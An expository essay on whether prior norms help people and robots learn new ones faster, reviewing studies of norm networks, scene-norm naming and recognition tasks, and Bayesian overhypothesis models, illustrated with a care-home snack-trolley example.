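# Do the norms an agent already has help it learn new ones faster? Evidence from people and machines

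## The question and the test that would answer it

Norm learning is how a newcomer to a community, whether a person or a machine, finds out what the members expect of one another. For example, a care worker in her first week at a residential home has to learn how the residents queue for the afternoon snack trolley. Each resident puts a cup on the counter and sits down again, and the order of the cups is the order of service. The new worker first serves the man standing nearest the trolley. Another resident frowns, a colleague points at the cups, and after two more afternoons the worker gets it right.

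She already knew many norms from her family, school and earlier jobs, including that people wait their turn. Perhaps knowing these norms made the cup norm easier to learn. It may also have made it harder, since the queues she knew were rows of standing people. The answer has practical value for designers of robots and software agents, because they can choose which norms a machine starts with. In an interview about early work on the problem, published by Brown University (2014), the example was a robot that looks after somebody's ailing mother but has no concept of politeness, respect or autonomy.

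### Norms, preferences and values

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform an action in a given context (a prescription) or not to perform it (a prohibition), provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that the others follow it too. They leave sanctions (a community's visible responses to violations, from frowns to penalties) out of the definition because a community may have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce.

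Norms differ from other regularities in behaviour because people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't insist that others do the same, so this is a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Habits and bodily convenience also produce regularities. People walk upright, for example, because it suits their anatomy. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than norms because they bear on many actions in many contexts, while a norm concerns a particular action in a particular context. A newcomer who only watches can confuse all of these. The care worker who has noticed the cups has learned a habit of the house, but to learn the norm she must also know that the residents will object if she ignores the cups.

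Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write the definition as a tuple:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the operator that prescribes or prohibits the action, and its force f is how strongly people demand compliance. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. Some researchers treat D as a continuum, for example from −1 (the strongest prohibitions) through 0 (permissions) to +1 (the strongest prescriptions). A newcomer can get some of these parts right and others wrong. The care worker might know the action but wrongly expect cups to count at breakfast too, or she might mistake a firm demand for a mild suggestion.

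A norm network is a set of linked norms that one agent holds. Norms may be linked, for instance, because the same context brings them to mind. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose a version in which each node is an instruction with its degree of demand, and the link between two nodes represents the probability that both become active in the same context. This is a hypothesis about the mind, and Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) concede in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* that they have no direct evidence yet of how people organise norms, apart from a correlation between how early people mention a norm and how many people mention it.

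### Where the question comes from

The idea of a norm network is part of a research programme at Brown and Tufts Universities. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that the human norm system has four properties: flexible learning within a general logical format, structured representations, activation by context, and continuous updating. Learning matters for engineering because, as Malle and Scheutz argued in *Learning How to Behave*, nobody can program the vast network of human norms into a robot in advance.

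The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for part of the work. Its *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) describes a completed project, led by Malle, that aimed to formalize norms and normative networks, study how norms come to mind, and examine how people and algorithms might learn them. DARPA described people as learning new norms "into the already complex norm network" by observation, inference and instruction.

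DARPA did not say whether the network helps an agent learn a new norm faster. It might, or it might only store norms and have no effect on learning speed. It might also slow learning down, because a new norm can conflict with existing ones. Reza Ghanadan, the DARPA programme manager, listed such conflicts among the properties that make norms hard for machines.

When members of the programme wrote about the speed of learning, they focused on the evidence available to the learner. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, imagine a person visiting a library for the first time. They write that how fast and how confidently he learns its norms will depend on how many people perform each behaviour, on those people's age, expertise and appearance, on how others respond, and on the signs on display. They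 do not list the norms he already has as a factor. The open questions at the end of Malle and colleagues' 2021 paper concern how the mind organises norms, tells contexts apart and activates the right norms in each, and none concerns the speed of learning.

### What earlier norms could supply

Sometimes an agent already has the norm it needs in a new setting. A worker who comes from another home where residents queue with cups needs to learn only that the same norm holds here. The content of her old norm helps her. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) describes an example from machine learning, in which the designers guided a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) with a set of norms and applied the same set in several domains. Such reuse can spare an agent much learning, but it is weak evidence on whether existing norms help an agent learn new ones faster, because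 an agent that carries its norms over intact has not had to learn one it lacked. The content of an old norm can also mislead. A worker whose last home had a standing queue will at first serve whoever stands in front, and she will have to unlearn that norm.

Earlier norms could also teach an agent what kinds of norms go together. If the care worker has already found that residents keep fixed seats at dinner and that nobody moves a newspaper left on a chair, she may suspect that in this house an object holds a place for its owner. When she first sees a row of cups on a counter, she may then guess that they are holding places too. Malle, Bello and Scheutz come closest to this idea when they discuss how a machine could recognise its surroundings. A few objects or people in a scene activate a few norms, and because norms are highly specific to contexts, even these few make one context much more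 likely than the others. The agent then looks for further features of that context. It also predicts additional norms, which it can check against what other people do or against how likely those norms are to occur together with the ones already active. They offer this as a design suggestion and report no test of it. The suggestion is also mainly about how an agent finds the norms that apply where it is, and the agent may already hold those norms.

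Links between norms may not help an agent learn new ones faster. Malle and colleagues describe a robot nurse assistant that starts with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. It later learns to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication. The robot already has the patient's room as a category and can attach the new norms to it, which might save time. But the new norms appear to contradict the old one, so the robot has to work out that they belong to narrower versions of the same context. The links could therefore make learning faster or slower, and only counting the trials the robot needs would show which.

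An agent may also have learned procedure, meaning how to find out what people expect. Malle, Bello and Scheutz sort the evidence for norms into explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Each kind has gaps that an experienced newcomer could have learned about. Compliance with a prohibition is usually invisible. People are rarely praised for ordinary compliance, such as standing in line, so a newcomer can infer little from the absence of praise. A worker on her fourth job may have learned to ask a colleague early and to watch faces, which would help her learn any norm, even one unrelated to those she holds. Normative competence is a convenient name for the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions what a community expects, and to act on it.

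Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from earlier norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a central idea in the field is that human minds contain some kind of norm system. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list rival accounts of how people acquire norms, including reinforcement learning, minimising prediction errors, shared intentionality and specialised adaptations. If people are born with a specialised system for picking up norms, a child has much of the skill before learning any norms, and later norms improve that skill less. If people instead build the skill through general learning, each community they join could make them better at learning the norms of the next.

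### The experiment

To answer the question, an experiment needs learners who differ only in the norms they already hold. They all have to learn the same new norm, and the experimenter counts the observations, corrections or trials each learner needs to reach a set level of accuracy. A lower count means faster learning. Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later learning, and it is negative when the earlier learning slows the later learning.

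People who have just learned ten norms in a laboratory are at ease with the task and may do better on an eleventh for that reason alone. The design therefore needs two control groups, one that has had the same practice with norms of another kind and one that has had no practice.

| Group | First phase | What members bring to the new norm |
|---|---|---|
| Related norms | Several norms of an invented community, with links to the norm to come | Content or structure, plus procedure and practice |
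| Unrelated norms | As many norms, equally hard, without such links | Procedure and practice |
| No norms | None of these norms | Only what everybody had at the start |

Suppose the group without norms needs 12 observations on average to learn a new norm, the group with unrelated norms needs 9, and the group with related norms needs 5. Practice and procedure then save three observations, and the relation between the norms saves four. An experiment without the unrelated-norms group would attribute all seven to the network. If the group with related norms instead needed 11 observations, against 9 for the group with unrelated norms, the relation would have slowed learning.

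Practice and procedure together save three observations, but that saving still combines skill at reading a community with familiarity with the screen and the questions. Another group, with a first phase on the same screen but without norms, would separate the two. To test structure alone, the experimenter must also keep the new norm out of the first phase, or the learners will simply reuse it. Testing whether connections matter beyond the number of norms requires a further comparison. Half of the learners with related norms could learn them all in one shared context, and the other half could learn the same norms across many contexts, so that both halves know the same norms but only the first has the connections between them.

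The new norm should also be arbitrary, so that nobody can guess its content from harm, benefit or common custom. Most people would guess at once that they should not push a resident out of the queue, and if everyone is right from the start, no group can learn faster than another. The experimenter should test prescriptions and prohibitions separately, because an observer learns so little from seeing someone comply with a prohibition. The questions should cover contexts where the norm holds and contexts where it does not, because people tie most of the prescriptions they name to a single setting, and a learner who applied the rule everywhere would otherwise pass. The experimenter should also ask whether others would object to a violation, to distinguish a norm from a preference. Answers must be judged against what the community does and demands, not by the learner's confidence, because a person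 can endorse an illusory norm that the community neither follows nor expects anyone to follow, according to a note in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*.

Every adult already has norms, so human participants in the group "without norms" lack only those of the invented community. The experiment with people therefore measures the effect of adding a few norms to the many they already have. A designer can copy a machine and give each copy a different set of norms, or none. This makes the comparison cleaner for machines, but the results may not hold for people.

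### Faster learning and better accuracy

Researchers often report a learner's accuracy at the end of training, but this does not measure learning speed. Two learners may both be 95% accurate after fifty observations, even if one reached 90% after five and the other after forty. Let a(n) be a learner's accuracy after n observations and c the criterion. Learning speed is then measured by n_c, the smallest n at which a(n) reaches c and stays at or above it.

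Suppose, again with invented figures, that the criterion is 90% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. One learner starts at 50%, gains five points per observation and needs eight observations. Another starts at 70%, gains the same five points and needs four. The second learner is faster by the definition above, and that may be all that matters to a care home, but only because of a higher starting point, since both gain the same amount from each observation. A third learner starts at 50%, gains ten points per observation and stalls at 80%. After three observations, this learner is at 80% while the first is at 65%, but the third never reaches the criterion. An experimenter should therefore record the whole learning curve as well as the number of observations needed, and should report how many learners never reach the criterion, because leaving them out makes a group look faster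 than it is.

How fast people recognise a norm is also a separate question from how fast they learn one. In their 2021 experiments, Malle and colleagues measured how many milliseconds people take to judge that a norm applies to a pictured scene. The participants already held those norms, and a person may recognise in a second a norm that took months to learn.

A simulation by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, incidentally shows that faster learning can be less accurate. Two artificial agents moved from a library into a boardroom and learned, from the answers of human participants, whether talking is permissible in each. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards both rooms. For the boardroom, the unsure agent began to converge earlier and ended with a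 narrower range of belief, from 0.69 to 0.91, against 0.62 to 1.0 for the other agent. But its range excluded the correct value of 1.0, since the participants had unanimously said that talking is allowed in a boardroom. The agents differed in how well they recognised their surroundings, not in the norms they held beforehand, and the figures come from a single run of each.

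## Measurements of how people's norms are organised

Links between norms can affect learning only if people store their norms as linked. The most direct evidence comes from two tasks that Malle and colleagues reported in 2021. In one, people name the norms that apply in a scene, and in the other, they judge norms that the experimenter names. Memory researchers make the same distinction between recalling words from a list and recognising them.

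### Naming and recognising norms

For the naming task, 119 people looked at photographs of everyday places. Each person saw four scenes: either a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom, or a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. A sentence before each picture gave the participant a role, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. Participants then had sixty seconds to type what they were supposed to do there. A second group typed what they were allowed to do, and a third what they were not allowed to do. Two coders counted answers with nearly the same meaning, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk", as one norm.

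People typed about six norms per scene. Although they could have written anything, they agreed fairly well. On average, each of a scene's ten most common prescriptions was named by 37% of participants, and each of its ten most common prohibitions by 27%.

In a larger follow-up, Malle and colleagues asked some participants what came to mind when they saw each scene, to test whether the pictures simply called up associations. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations, so people seem to draw on norms when asked what one is supposed to do.

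The recognition task used the same pictures. The analysis included 322 of the 350 people who completed it. Participants saw 14 actions under each picture, one at a time, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven were actions that people in the first study had often named for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
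|---|---|---|---|
| Norms typed per scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Top-ten norms that appeared in one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Yes answers to norms from the same scene | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Yes answers to norms from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to answer yes, same scene | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to answer yes, other scenes | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted a scene's own prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than prescriptions from other scenes. Malle and colleagues infer that the picture had activated the scene's prescriptions before the question appeared. People were slower to accept the scene's own prohibitions than those from other scenes, although a replication then under way found no difference. Participants also found it harder to tell a scene's own norms from those of other scenes when the norms were prohibitions. They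 scored 0.50 for prohibitions and 1.44 for prescriptions on d', a measure of discrimination on which 0 means guessing.

Malle and colleagues' explanation is that it is useful to have prescriptions ready because they tell a person what to do on entering a place. Calling up every action that a library forbids would be wasteful, since most of them would never occur to the visitor. People may think of a prohibition only when they consider the action. If so, a context brings a bundle of prescriptions to mind. The two tasks give little sign of such bundles for prohibitions.

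### How much content could carry over

The specificity figures bear directly on what an experienced newcomer can reuse. The eight lists of top-ten prescriptions have 80 entries, and 70 of these appear in one scene only. The other ten are five norms that appear in two scenes each. Suppose somebody knows the ten main prescriptions of seven of these scenes and then enters the eighth for the first time. On average she already knows 1.25 of its ten prescriptions. For prohibitions the same calculation gives about five out of ten. (In 2020 Malle and colleagues put the share of unique prohibitions at 46% in what appear to be the same data, which makes little difference here.)

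She therefore arrives with few norms about what to do in the new place and more about what to avoid. If her earlier norms help her learn its prescriptions faster, they must do so mainly through structure or procedure, because they supply little of the content.

This inference depends on how well the 87.5% figure measures specificity. The figure may be too high because Malle and colleagues chose scenes that differed from each other. They acknowledge this limitation in 2021 but write that specificity "may have been lower" than it would be across eight eating establishments. This seems backwards, because eight restaurants would surely share more norms than a cave and a boardroom do. They add, reasonably, that formal and informal restaurants still have different norms.

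The naming task also counts only what people think of within a minute, so it can miss norms that apply in a place. When the experimenter named prescriptions from other scenes, participants said that 51% of them applied. That figure probably overstates how many prescriptions are shared, because the researchers left out actions that would have been absurd elsewhere, such as checking out books in a public restroom, and participants leaned towards answering yes. The true proportion probably lies between the two results.

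How often a newcomer's existing habits will be right also depends on the place she enters. Sarathy and colleagues reported in 2017 that participants judged 75% of the actions from other scenes permissible on the jogging path but only 43% in the library, where those actions included running, eating and filling boxes.

The count also depends on how finely one divides norms. In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues note that norms range from specific ones, such as holding out one's hand after the other person does, to general ones, such as "showing respect". Being quiet in a library and listening in a boardroom are two norms by the coders' standard, but both may be ways of respecting other people. If people also hold the general norm, their norms overlap more across contexts than the lists suggest. But a general norm leaves much to learn. A new care worker who knows that she should respect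 the residents can't deduce from this that a row of cups is a queue. Knowing the general norm may help her make sense of the cups once she has seen somebody object, which is closer to help from structure than to reuse of content.

The comparison between scenes also covers only one kind of newcomer, someone who moves between places within one society, such as from a library to a beach. Migrants and people who change employers often enter a familiar kind of place in an unfamiliar community, such as another country's library or another company's boardroom. A norm may be highly specific to libraries and still hold in nearly all of them. The scene studies did not compare communities, so they don't show how much of their knowledge of norms these newcomers can reuse. The more serious risk for them may be that the place looks familiar but one of its norms is different.

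### Whether the norms are linked to each other

Norms can come to mind together without forming a network. The 2021 study's evidence of structure is that people tended to name widely shared norms earlier. Sarathy and colleagues report that, for the library scene, 84% of participants listed reading as a permitted action, on average about second. Only 32% listed being quiet, on average between seventh and eighth. Across all scenes and types of norm, the correlation between position and agreement was −0.26.

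This correlation is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation. It also has a simpler explanation than a network. People would still recall the stronger norms first if they stored each library norm separately, with no links between them.

In 2019 Malle and colleagues published a drawing of a norm network for the library, with larger circles for the prescriptions that more people had named. They reported that the norms for a context clustered together and proposed that the most widely shared ones form a core, with weaker norms around it. But the drawing pools answers from the whole sample. Suppose that half of the participants know only that one should be quiet and whisper, while the other half know only that one should return books and pay fines. A pooled map would show four norms in two clusters, although each participant knows only two of the norms. To map one person's norms, researchers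 would need many lists from that person, but participants in the 2021 study saw each scene once and typed about six norms for it.

Malle and colleagues also expect norm networks to have "small-world" properties. In a small-world network, each node links directly to only a few others and the nodes form tight clusters, but a short chain of links connects any two nodes. Each cluster would contain the norms of one context, and a few norms that hold in several contexts would connect the clusters. Networks of word meanings have this form, and they think norm networks would be even more clustered and have even fewer links because norms are so specific to contexts. They presented this as an expectation in 2019 and still listed it as an open question in 2021.

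Norms may also be tied to single features of a setting rather than grouped by context. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015) considered two models of how norms come to mind, and the 2019 paper explains them in more detail. In the first, a person notices enough features to recognise a library, and this recognition activates the library's norms as a set. In the second, single features activate single norms. A chair activates a norm about chairs and somebody else's phone activates one about phones, without the person having to decide what sort of place she is in. In this model, the right norms come to mind together because the objects that activate them are found together.

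In the first model, a newcomer stores a new norm with the others for its context and applies it only there. In the second, the newcomer links the norm to an object and might apply it wherever that object appears, even where the norm does not hold. The second model also gives less reason to expect that knowing many norms of a place makes the next one easier to learn, since the norms are not directly connected. The recognition task cannot show which model is right, because a photograph of a library shows both the kind of place and the objects in it.

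Links of the wrong kind could even cause mistakes. Malle and colleagues (2021) point out that people closely associate tables with chairs, but are expected to eat at tables and sit on chairs. If norms followed only associations of meaning, a learner would often apply an instruction to the wrong object. It is unknown how people avoid this.

### What happens to one norm when another changes

Some psychologists have looked for links between norms by manipulating one and seeing what else changes. *Beyond the single norm* (Sparkman and Weber, 2023) summarises early work by Harvey and Enzle (1981), who proposed that people hold norms about helping and norms about transgressions in one mental model, at varying distances from each other. People who had witnessed a possible transgression were more likely to offer help if the experimenters had activated a helping norm closely related to the transgression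 than if they had activated a remote one. Harvey and Enzle took this as a sign that activation spreads through a network of norms, as it does between related words in memory.

In *A focus theory of normative conduct* (1990), Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren reported a similar gradient for littering. Their theory holds that norms guide behaviour mainly when something brings them to mind. People littered least after a message against littering, somewhat more after one about recycling, and more again after one about voting, so the effect weakened as the norm in the message became less related to littering. In both studies, though, people presumably already held the norm against littering or the norm about helping, so the messages prompted them to act on it rather than teaching it to them.

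Sparkman and Weber's study of offshore wind power in the north-eastern United States is closer to learning, because it measured what people believe about a community. They drew up 50 statements, such as that wind farms will create local jobs or that the environment should come before economic growth. A representative sample of 1,000 residents then estimated how many people in the region agreed with each statement, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone).

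Of the 1,225 pairs of estimates, 845 were significantly correlated after a correction for the number of tests, but most of the correlations were weak, with a median strength of 0.20. For statements on the same subject, the median was 0.37. In a second study, 197 people sorted the statements into groups by meaning. The more often people put two statements together, the more strongly the estimates for them had correlated in the first study (r = 0.49). People thus tend to think that similar opinions are similarly common. They may infer how common one opinion is from how common they think the other is or, as Sparkman and Weber acknowledge, they may have noticed that similar opinions really are similarly common.

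The third study used an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. About a fifth of the 2,474 participants received no information. Each of the others read one true poll result, for instance that 85% of people in the region consider offshore wind a good source of energy. Everybody then estimated the popularity of all 50 statements. Average estimates for the statement in the poll rose by 0.35 to 1.01 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the statement.

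Estimates for other statements rose too, especially for those that had been closely linked to the one in the poll. In the statistical model, the average estimate is 4.04 for a statement with no correlation to the one in the poll and 4.24 for one with a correlation of 0.60, which is near the top of the observed range. At the median correlation, the implied shift is less than a tenth of a point.

Sparkman and Weber also asked whether a change in one estimate can affect another that it doesn't correlate with, through a third that correlates with both. For example, estimates of how many people think turbines spoil a visit to the shore did not correlate with estimates of how many consider nuclear power risky, but both correlated with estimates of how many think turbines spoil the untouched ocean. The experiment found a small indirect effect of this kind. The evidence for it is weak (p = 0.043),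 although three of four further analyses supported it.

The researchers expected that changing broad beliefs would shift narrow ones more than the reverse, but they found no reliable difference. One might expect this asymmetry if general norms, such as showing respect, help people learn specific ones. The test manipulated only two statements, so it does not rule out an asymmetry.

Most of the 50 statements are not norms in the sense used here. For example, the statement that offshore wind will lower energy prices is an opinion about the economy, not a rule for how to act in a particular context. Participants estimated how widespread such opinions are, which resembles the prevalence of a norm but leaves out whether people demand compliance.

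Even so, the third study shows a process that could speed up norm learning. When people received evidence about one belief in a community, they also changed their estimates of other beliefs about which they had received no evidence. A learner who does this needs fewer observations if the norms they link also go together in the new community, and more if they don't. Sparkman and Weber measured how far the estimates moved after a single message, but not how much evidence people needed before their estimates became accurate. Like the scene studies, their experiment therefore doesn't show how fast people learn.

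### One norm system or several

Researchers who look for a norm network assume that norms are similar enough to be stored together. Westra and Andrews doubt this. They define a normative regularity as a pattern of behavioural conformity within a community that is socially maintained, meaning that other people's responses give members an incentive to conform. They deliberately leave open what goes on in people's heads. Their thesis, normative pluralism, is that many processes produce such regularities and vary from norm to norm and from person to person.

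They describe five ways of acquiring norms. People can be told a norm, as when a traveller reads in a guidebook how much to tip. They can infer it from what others seem to expect. They can copy the majority or people with prestige, without thinking about anybody's expectations. They can also learn from reward and punishment. Someone who keeps getting jostled for standing still on an escalator may start to walk without ever forming a rule about it. Some norms, such as those on the care of infants, may build on inherited dispositions.

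If Westra and Andrews are right, the tasks of Malle and colleagues cover only some of a person's norms. Both tasks rely on words, so they favour norms that people can state. The escalator walker might type nothing about walking, even though she follows the norm every day. On their account, the tipping norm is stored as a sentence and the escalator norm as an expectation of being jostled, so knowing one might not help a person learn the other. Existing norms could then speed up the learning of some new norms but not others.

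The recognition task suggests that prescriptions and prohibitions come to mind in different ways, even though both are stated norms. This fits pluralism, but it also fits a single system that retrieves the two differently. Westra and Andrews argue mainly that each process is a plausible source of some norms, and they treat how the processes are related as an empirical question. They also allow that a norm can change format, for instance when people reflect on a habit learned through reward and punishment and turn it into an explicit rule.

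## Formal models of learning with and without prior norms

Bayesian probability theory lets us calculate how much a newcomer's beliefs about which norms go together help her when they hold in the new community and hurt her when they don't. The calculation starts from her prior, which is the probability she gives each possible norm before seeing any evidence from that community.

### Updating in odds form

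Odds compare the probabilities of two possibilities. If a learner thinks norm T three times as probable as its rival R, the odds of T against R are 3 to 1. Bayes' rule tells the learner how to change these odds after an observation e:

P(T | e) / P(R | e) = [P(T) / P(R)] × [P(e | T) / P(e | R)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if T is the norm than if R is. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged because the observation fits both norms equally well. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so n observations that each have a ratio of 2 increase the odds by a factor of 2ⁿ.

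Earlier norms can change the prior odds, which moves the learner's starting point, or they can help the learner get more out of each observation, which raises the likelihood ratio.

### Eight possible norms for the snack trolley

Suppose a new care worker knows that the residents have some rule for who gets the first snack, and she can think of eight candidates. The order could follow the cups on the counter, a row of napkins next to them, where the residents stand, where they sit, their age, their room number, their frailty or how long they have lived in the home. Each time she watches the trolley, what she sees is twice as probable under the true rule as under any of the other seven.

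With equal priors, each rule starts at a probability of 1/8, so the odds of the true rule against its seven rivals together are 1:7. Each observation doubles the true rule's odds against each rival, and therefore against all seven together. The odds rise to 2:7, 4:7, 8:7, 16:7, 32:7 and 64:7. The true rule's probability is the first number divided by the sum of both. After five observations it is 32/39, or 82%. After six it is 64/71, or 90.1%, so she needs six observations to pass 90%.

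Now suppose a worker suspects, from the seats at dinner and the newspapers on chairs, that people in this house use objects to reserve places. She therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to the family of two rules that involve objects, with 0.4 for the cups and 0.4 for the napkins. The other six rules share the remaining 0.2, so each gets 1/30.

If the true rule is the one about cups, her prior odds on it are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2:3. Three observations raise the odds to 16:3, a probability of 84%, and a fourth raises them to 32:3, or 91%, so she needs four observations.

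If the true rule is age, she starts by giving it a probability of 1/30, or odds of 1:29. After eight observations the odds are 256:29, a probability of 89.8%, which is just short of the criterion. After the ninth they are 512:29, or 94.6%, so she needs nine observations to meet it.

Her earlier norms save her two observations when they point the right way and cost her three when they don't. Let q be the share of new norms that fall in the family. Her average is then

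4q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 5q

and this is below six only if q is greater than 0.6. If 80% of the house's new norms involve objects, as her prior implies, she needs five observations on average and saves one. If only a quarter do, which is what one would expect if all eight rules were equally common, she needs 7.75 and would have done better with no expectations at all.

The exact break-even point depends on rounding. With a criterion of 89% instead of 90%, eight observations are enough for a norm outside the family, the other two counts stay the same, and the break-even point drops to 50%. Regardless of rounding, an expectation helps overall only if it is right often enough to make up for the cases where it is wrong.

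Stronger expectations need not help more, as the same calculation shows for other priors:

| Prior on the family of two | Observations if the norm is in the family | Observations if it is not | Share of norms in the family at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal priors) | 6 | 6 | no difference |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 60% |
| 0.98 | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | never | 100% |

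Raising the prior from 0.8 to 0.98 doesn't help her learn faster, because she still needs four observations to tell cups from napkins. When the rule lies outside the family, the higher prior means she needs three more observations. A worker who is certain that the rule involves objects will never learn that it is about age, because doubling a probability of zero still gives zero.

The example counts observations until the learner is confident, and a test of her behaviour would give different numbers. Suppose she acts on whichever rule looks most probable. With equal priors, she gets the order right after one observation. With the prior of 0.8, she is also right after one if the rule is the cups, but needs four if it is age. By this measure, a correct expectation improves only the guess she makes before seeing anything, while a wrong one delays her by three observations. Real observations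 are also less regular. Some would favour a rival rule by accident, so four, six and nine are best read as rough averages.

### How a learner acquires such a prior

The worker's 0.8 came from other norms of the same house. Such a belief is an overhypothesis, a general belief about what kinds of norms a community has, drawn from norms already learned. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term in 1955 with an example about bags of marbles. Somebody empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. If she then draws a black marble from a new bag, she can be fairly sure that the rest of that bag is black too. She could infer little from one marble if she had never seen the other bags.

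*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turns this into a mathematical model with three levels. At the lowest level, each bag i has its own mix of colours, θᵢ. The middle level describes the whole stack with two quantities, α and β. β is the average mix of colours across bags, and α describes how mixed the individual bags are. If α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and if it is large, each bag's mix is close to β. The top level holds the learner's initial expectations about α and β, which the modeller supplies. The learner sees only marbles and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the bags and the stack at the same time.

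For fixed α and β, the expected share of a colour in a new bag, after n draws of which y had that colour, is

(αβ + y) / (α + n)

where β is the colour's average share in the stack. With two equally common colours, α = 1 and one black marble, the expected share of black is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With α = 0.02 it is 1.01/1.02, or 0.99. The marble is the same in both cases, but it tells the learner far more if she already knows that bags tend to be uniform.

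Kemp and colleagues applied the model to an experiment in which Nisbett and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unknown island tribe. People concluded that nearly everyone in the tribe had brown skin, but not that most were obese. Kemp and colleagues gave the model data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes. Skin colour was uniform within each tribe, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. After one observation from a new tribe, the model's expected share with brown skin was 0.99, and one observation was almost as informative as 20. The model needed many more observations to estimate the obesity rate. A comparison model, with α and β fixed in advance, gave 0.75 for both traits, and the data on the other 20 tribes did not improve its estimates.

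Kemp and colleagues chose those 20 tribes themselves. The match with people's answers shows that suitable experience would be enough to produce those answers, but not that the participants had learned their expectations from such experience.

For a newcomer to a community, each bag could stand for an occasion, such as dinner or the snack trolley, and the colour of a marble for the rule one resident follows there. β then covers the newcomer's expectation about the content of the rules, for example that objects hold places, which fails if the trolley has a new kind of rule. α covers her expectation that all the residents follow the same rule on any one occasion, which helps even if the rule is unlike any she has met. Similarly, a learner who believes only that bags are uniform will see one green marble and expect a green bag, while a learner who believes that every bag is either black or white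 can't explain it.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates agents that assume everyone else follows one shared set of norms, which is much like assuming a small α. This lets them pool their observations of different individuals. But the agents have nothing like β. Their prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for each norm, so learning that one norm holds doesn't make a similar norm more probable.

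The number of norms a newcomer must learn before she holds a prior of 0.8 depends on how firmly she held her initial view. Suppose she starts by giving the family its even share of 0.25 and treats this as if it rested on w earlier norms. After k norms, all of them in the family, her prior is (0.25w + k)/(w + k). If w = 1, three norms take her to 0.81, but if w = 4, she needs eleven to reach 0.8. The mathematics does not determine w. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a hierarchical model moves the unexplained assumptions up a level without removing them. They hope the assumptions at the top can be simple enough that nobody objects to them.

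The model also predicts that learners acquire an overhypothesis best from a few examples in each of many categories. Kemp and colleagues divided 64 marbles evenly among different numbers of uniform bags, and two marbles from each of 32 bags worked best. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the learner knew those bags well but could conclude little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it could learn nothing about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the others in its bag match it. If norm learning follows the same pattern, a newcomer who has seen two residents on each of many kinds of occasion will be better prepared for a new kind than one who has watched only dinner for a month.

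Evidence that learned overhypotheses speed up later learning comes from studies of how children learn words, not norms. Smith and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories, with two objects in each. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the children extended the name of a new object to others of the same shape in 70% of choices, and in 65% in a replication, which children do not normally do at 19 months. The training also significantly increased the number of object names they used in everyday life. Children who saw the same pairs of objects without hearing names did not learn to group new objects by shape. The model of Kemp and colleagues reproduces the preference for shape but does not explain this second result, because it predicts that these children would also generalise to new categories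 if they understood which objects belonged together.

A learner can limit the damage from a wrong overhypothesis by keeping several. In an extended version of the model, categories fall into kinds, each with its own α and β, and the learner must infer the number of kinds. Given two categories of solid objects and two of substances, with two examples of each, this version inferred that shape matters for solids and material for substances. The prior favours few kinds but always gives a new one some probability. With the setting Kemp and colleagues used, a tenth category has a probability of 0.5/9.5, about 5%, of starting its own kind before the learner has seen any examples of it. A care worker who learned this way could expect objects to hold places at meals without expecting them to do so in the medicine round.

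Long experience may still make people slow to consider unusual possibilities. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* reports that children were more open than adults about what form a causal relationship can take. In one such form, an effect needs two causes together, as a microwave needs both power and a pressed button. A hierarchical Bayesian model would predict this difference between children and adults if adults have stronger priors. The finding concerns causal relationships and may not hold for norms.

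### Overhypotheses about moral rules

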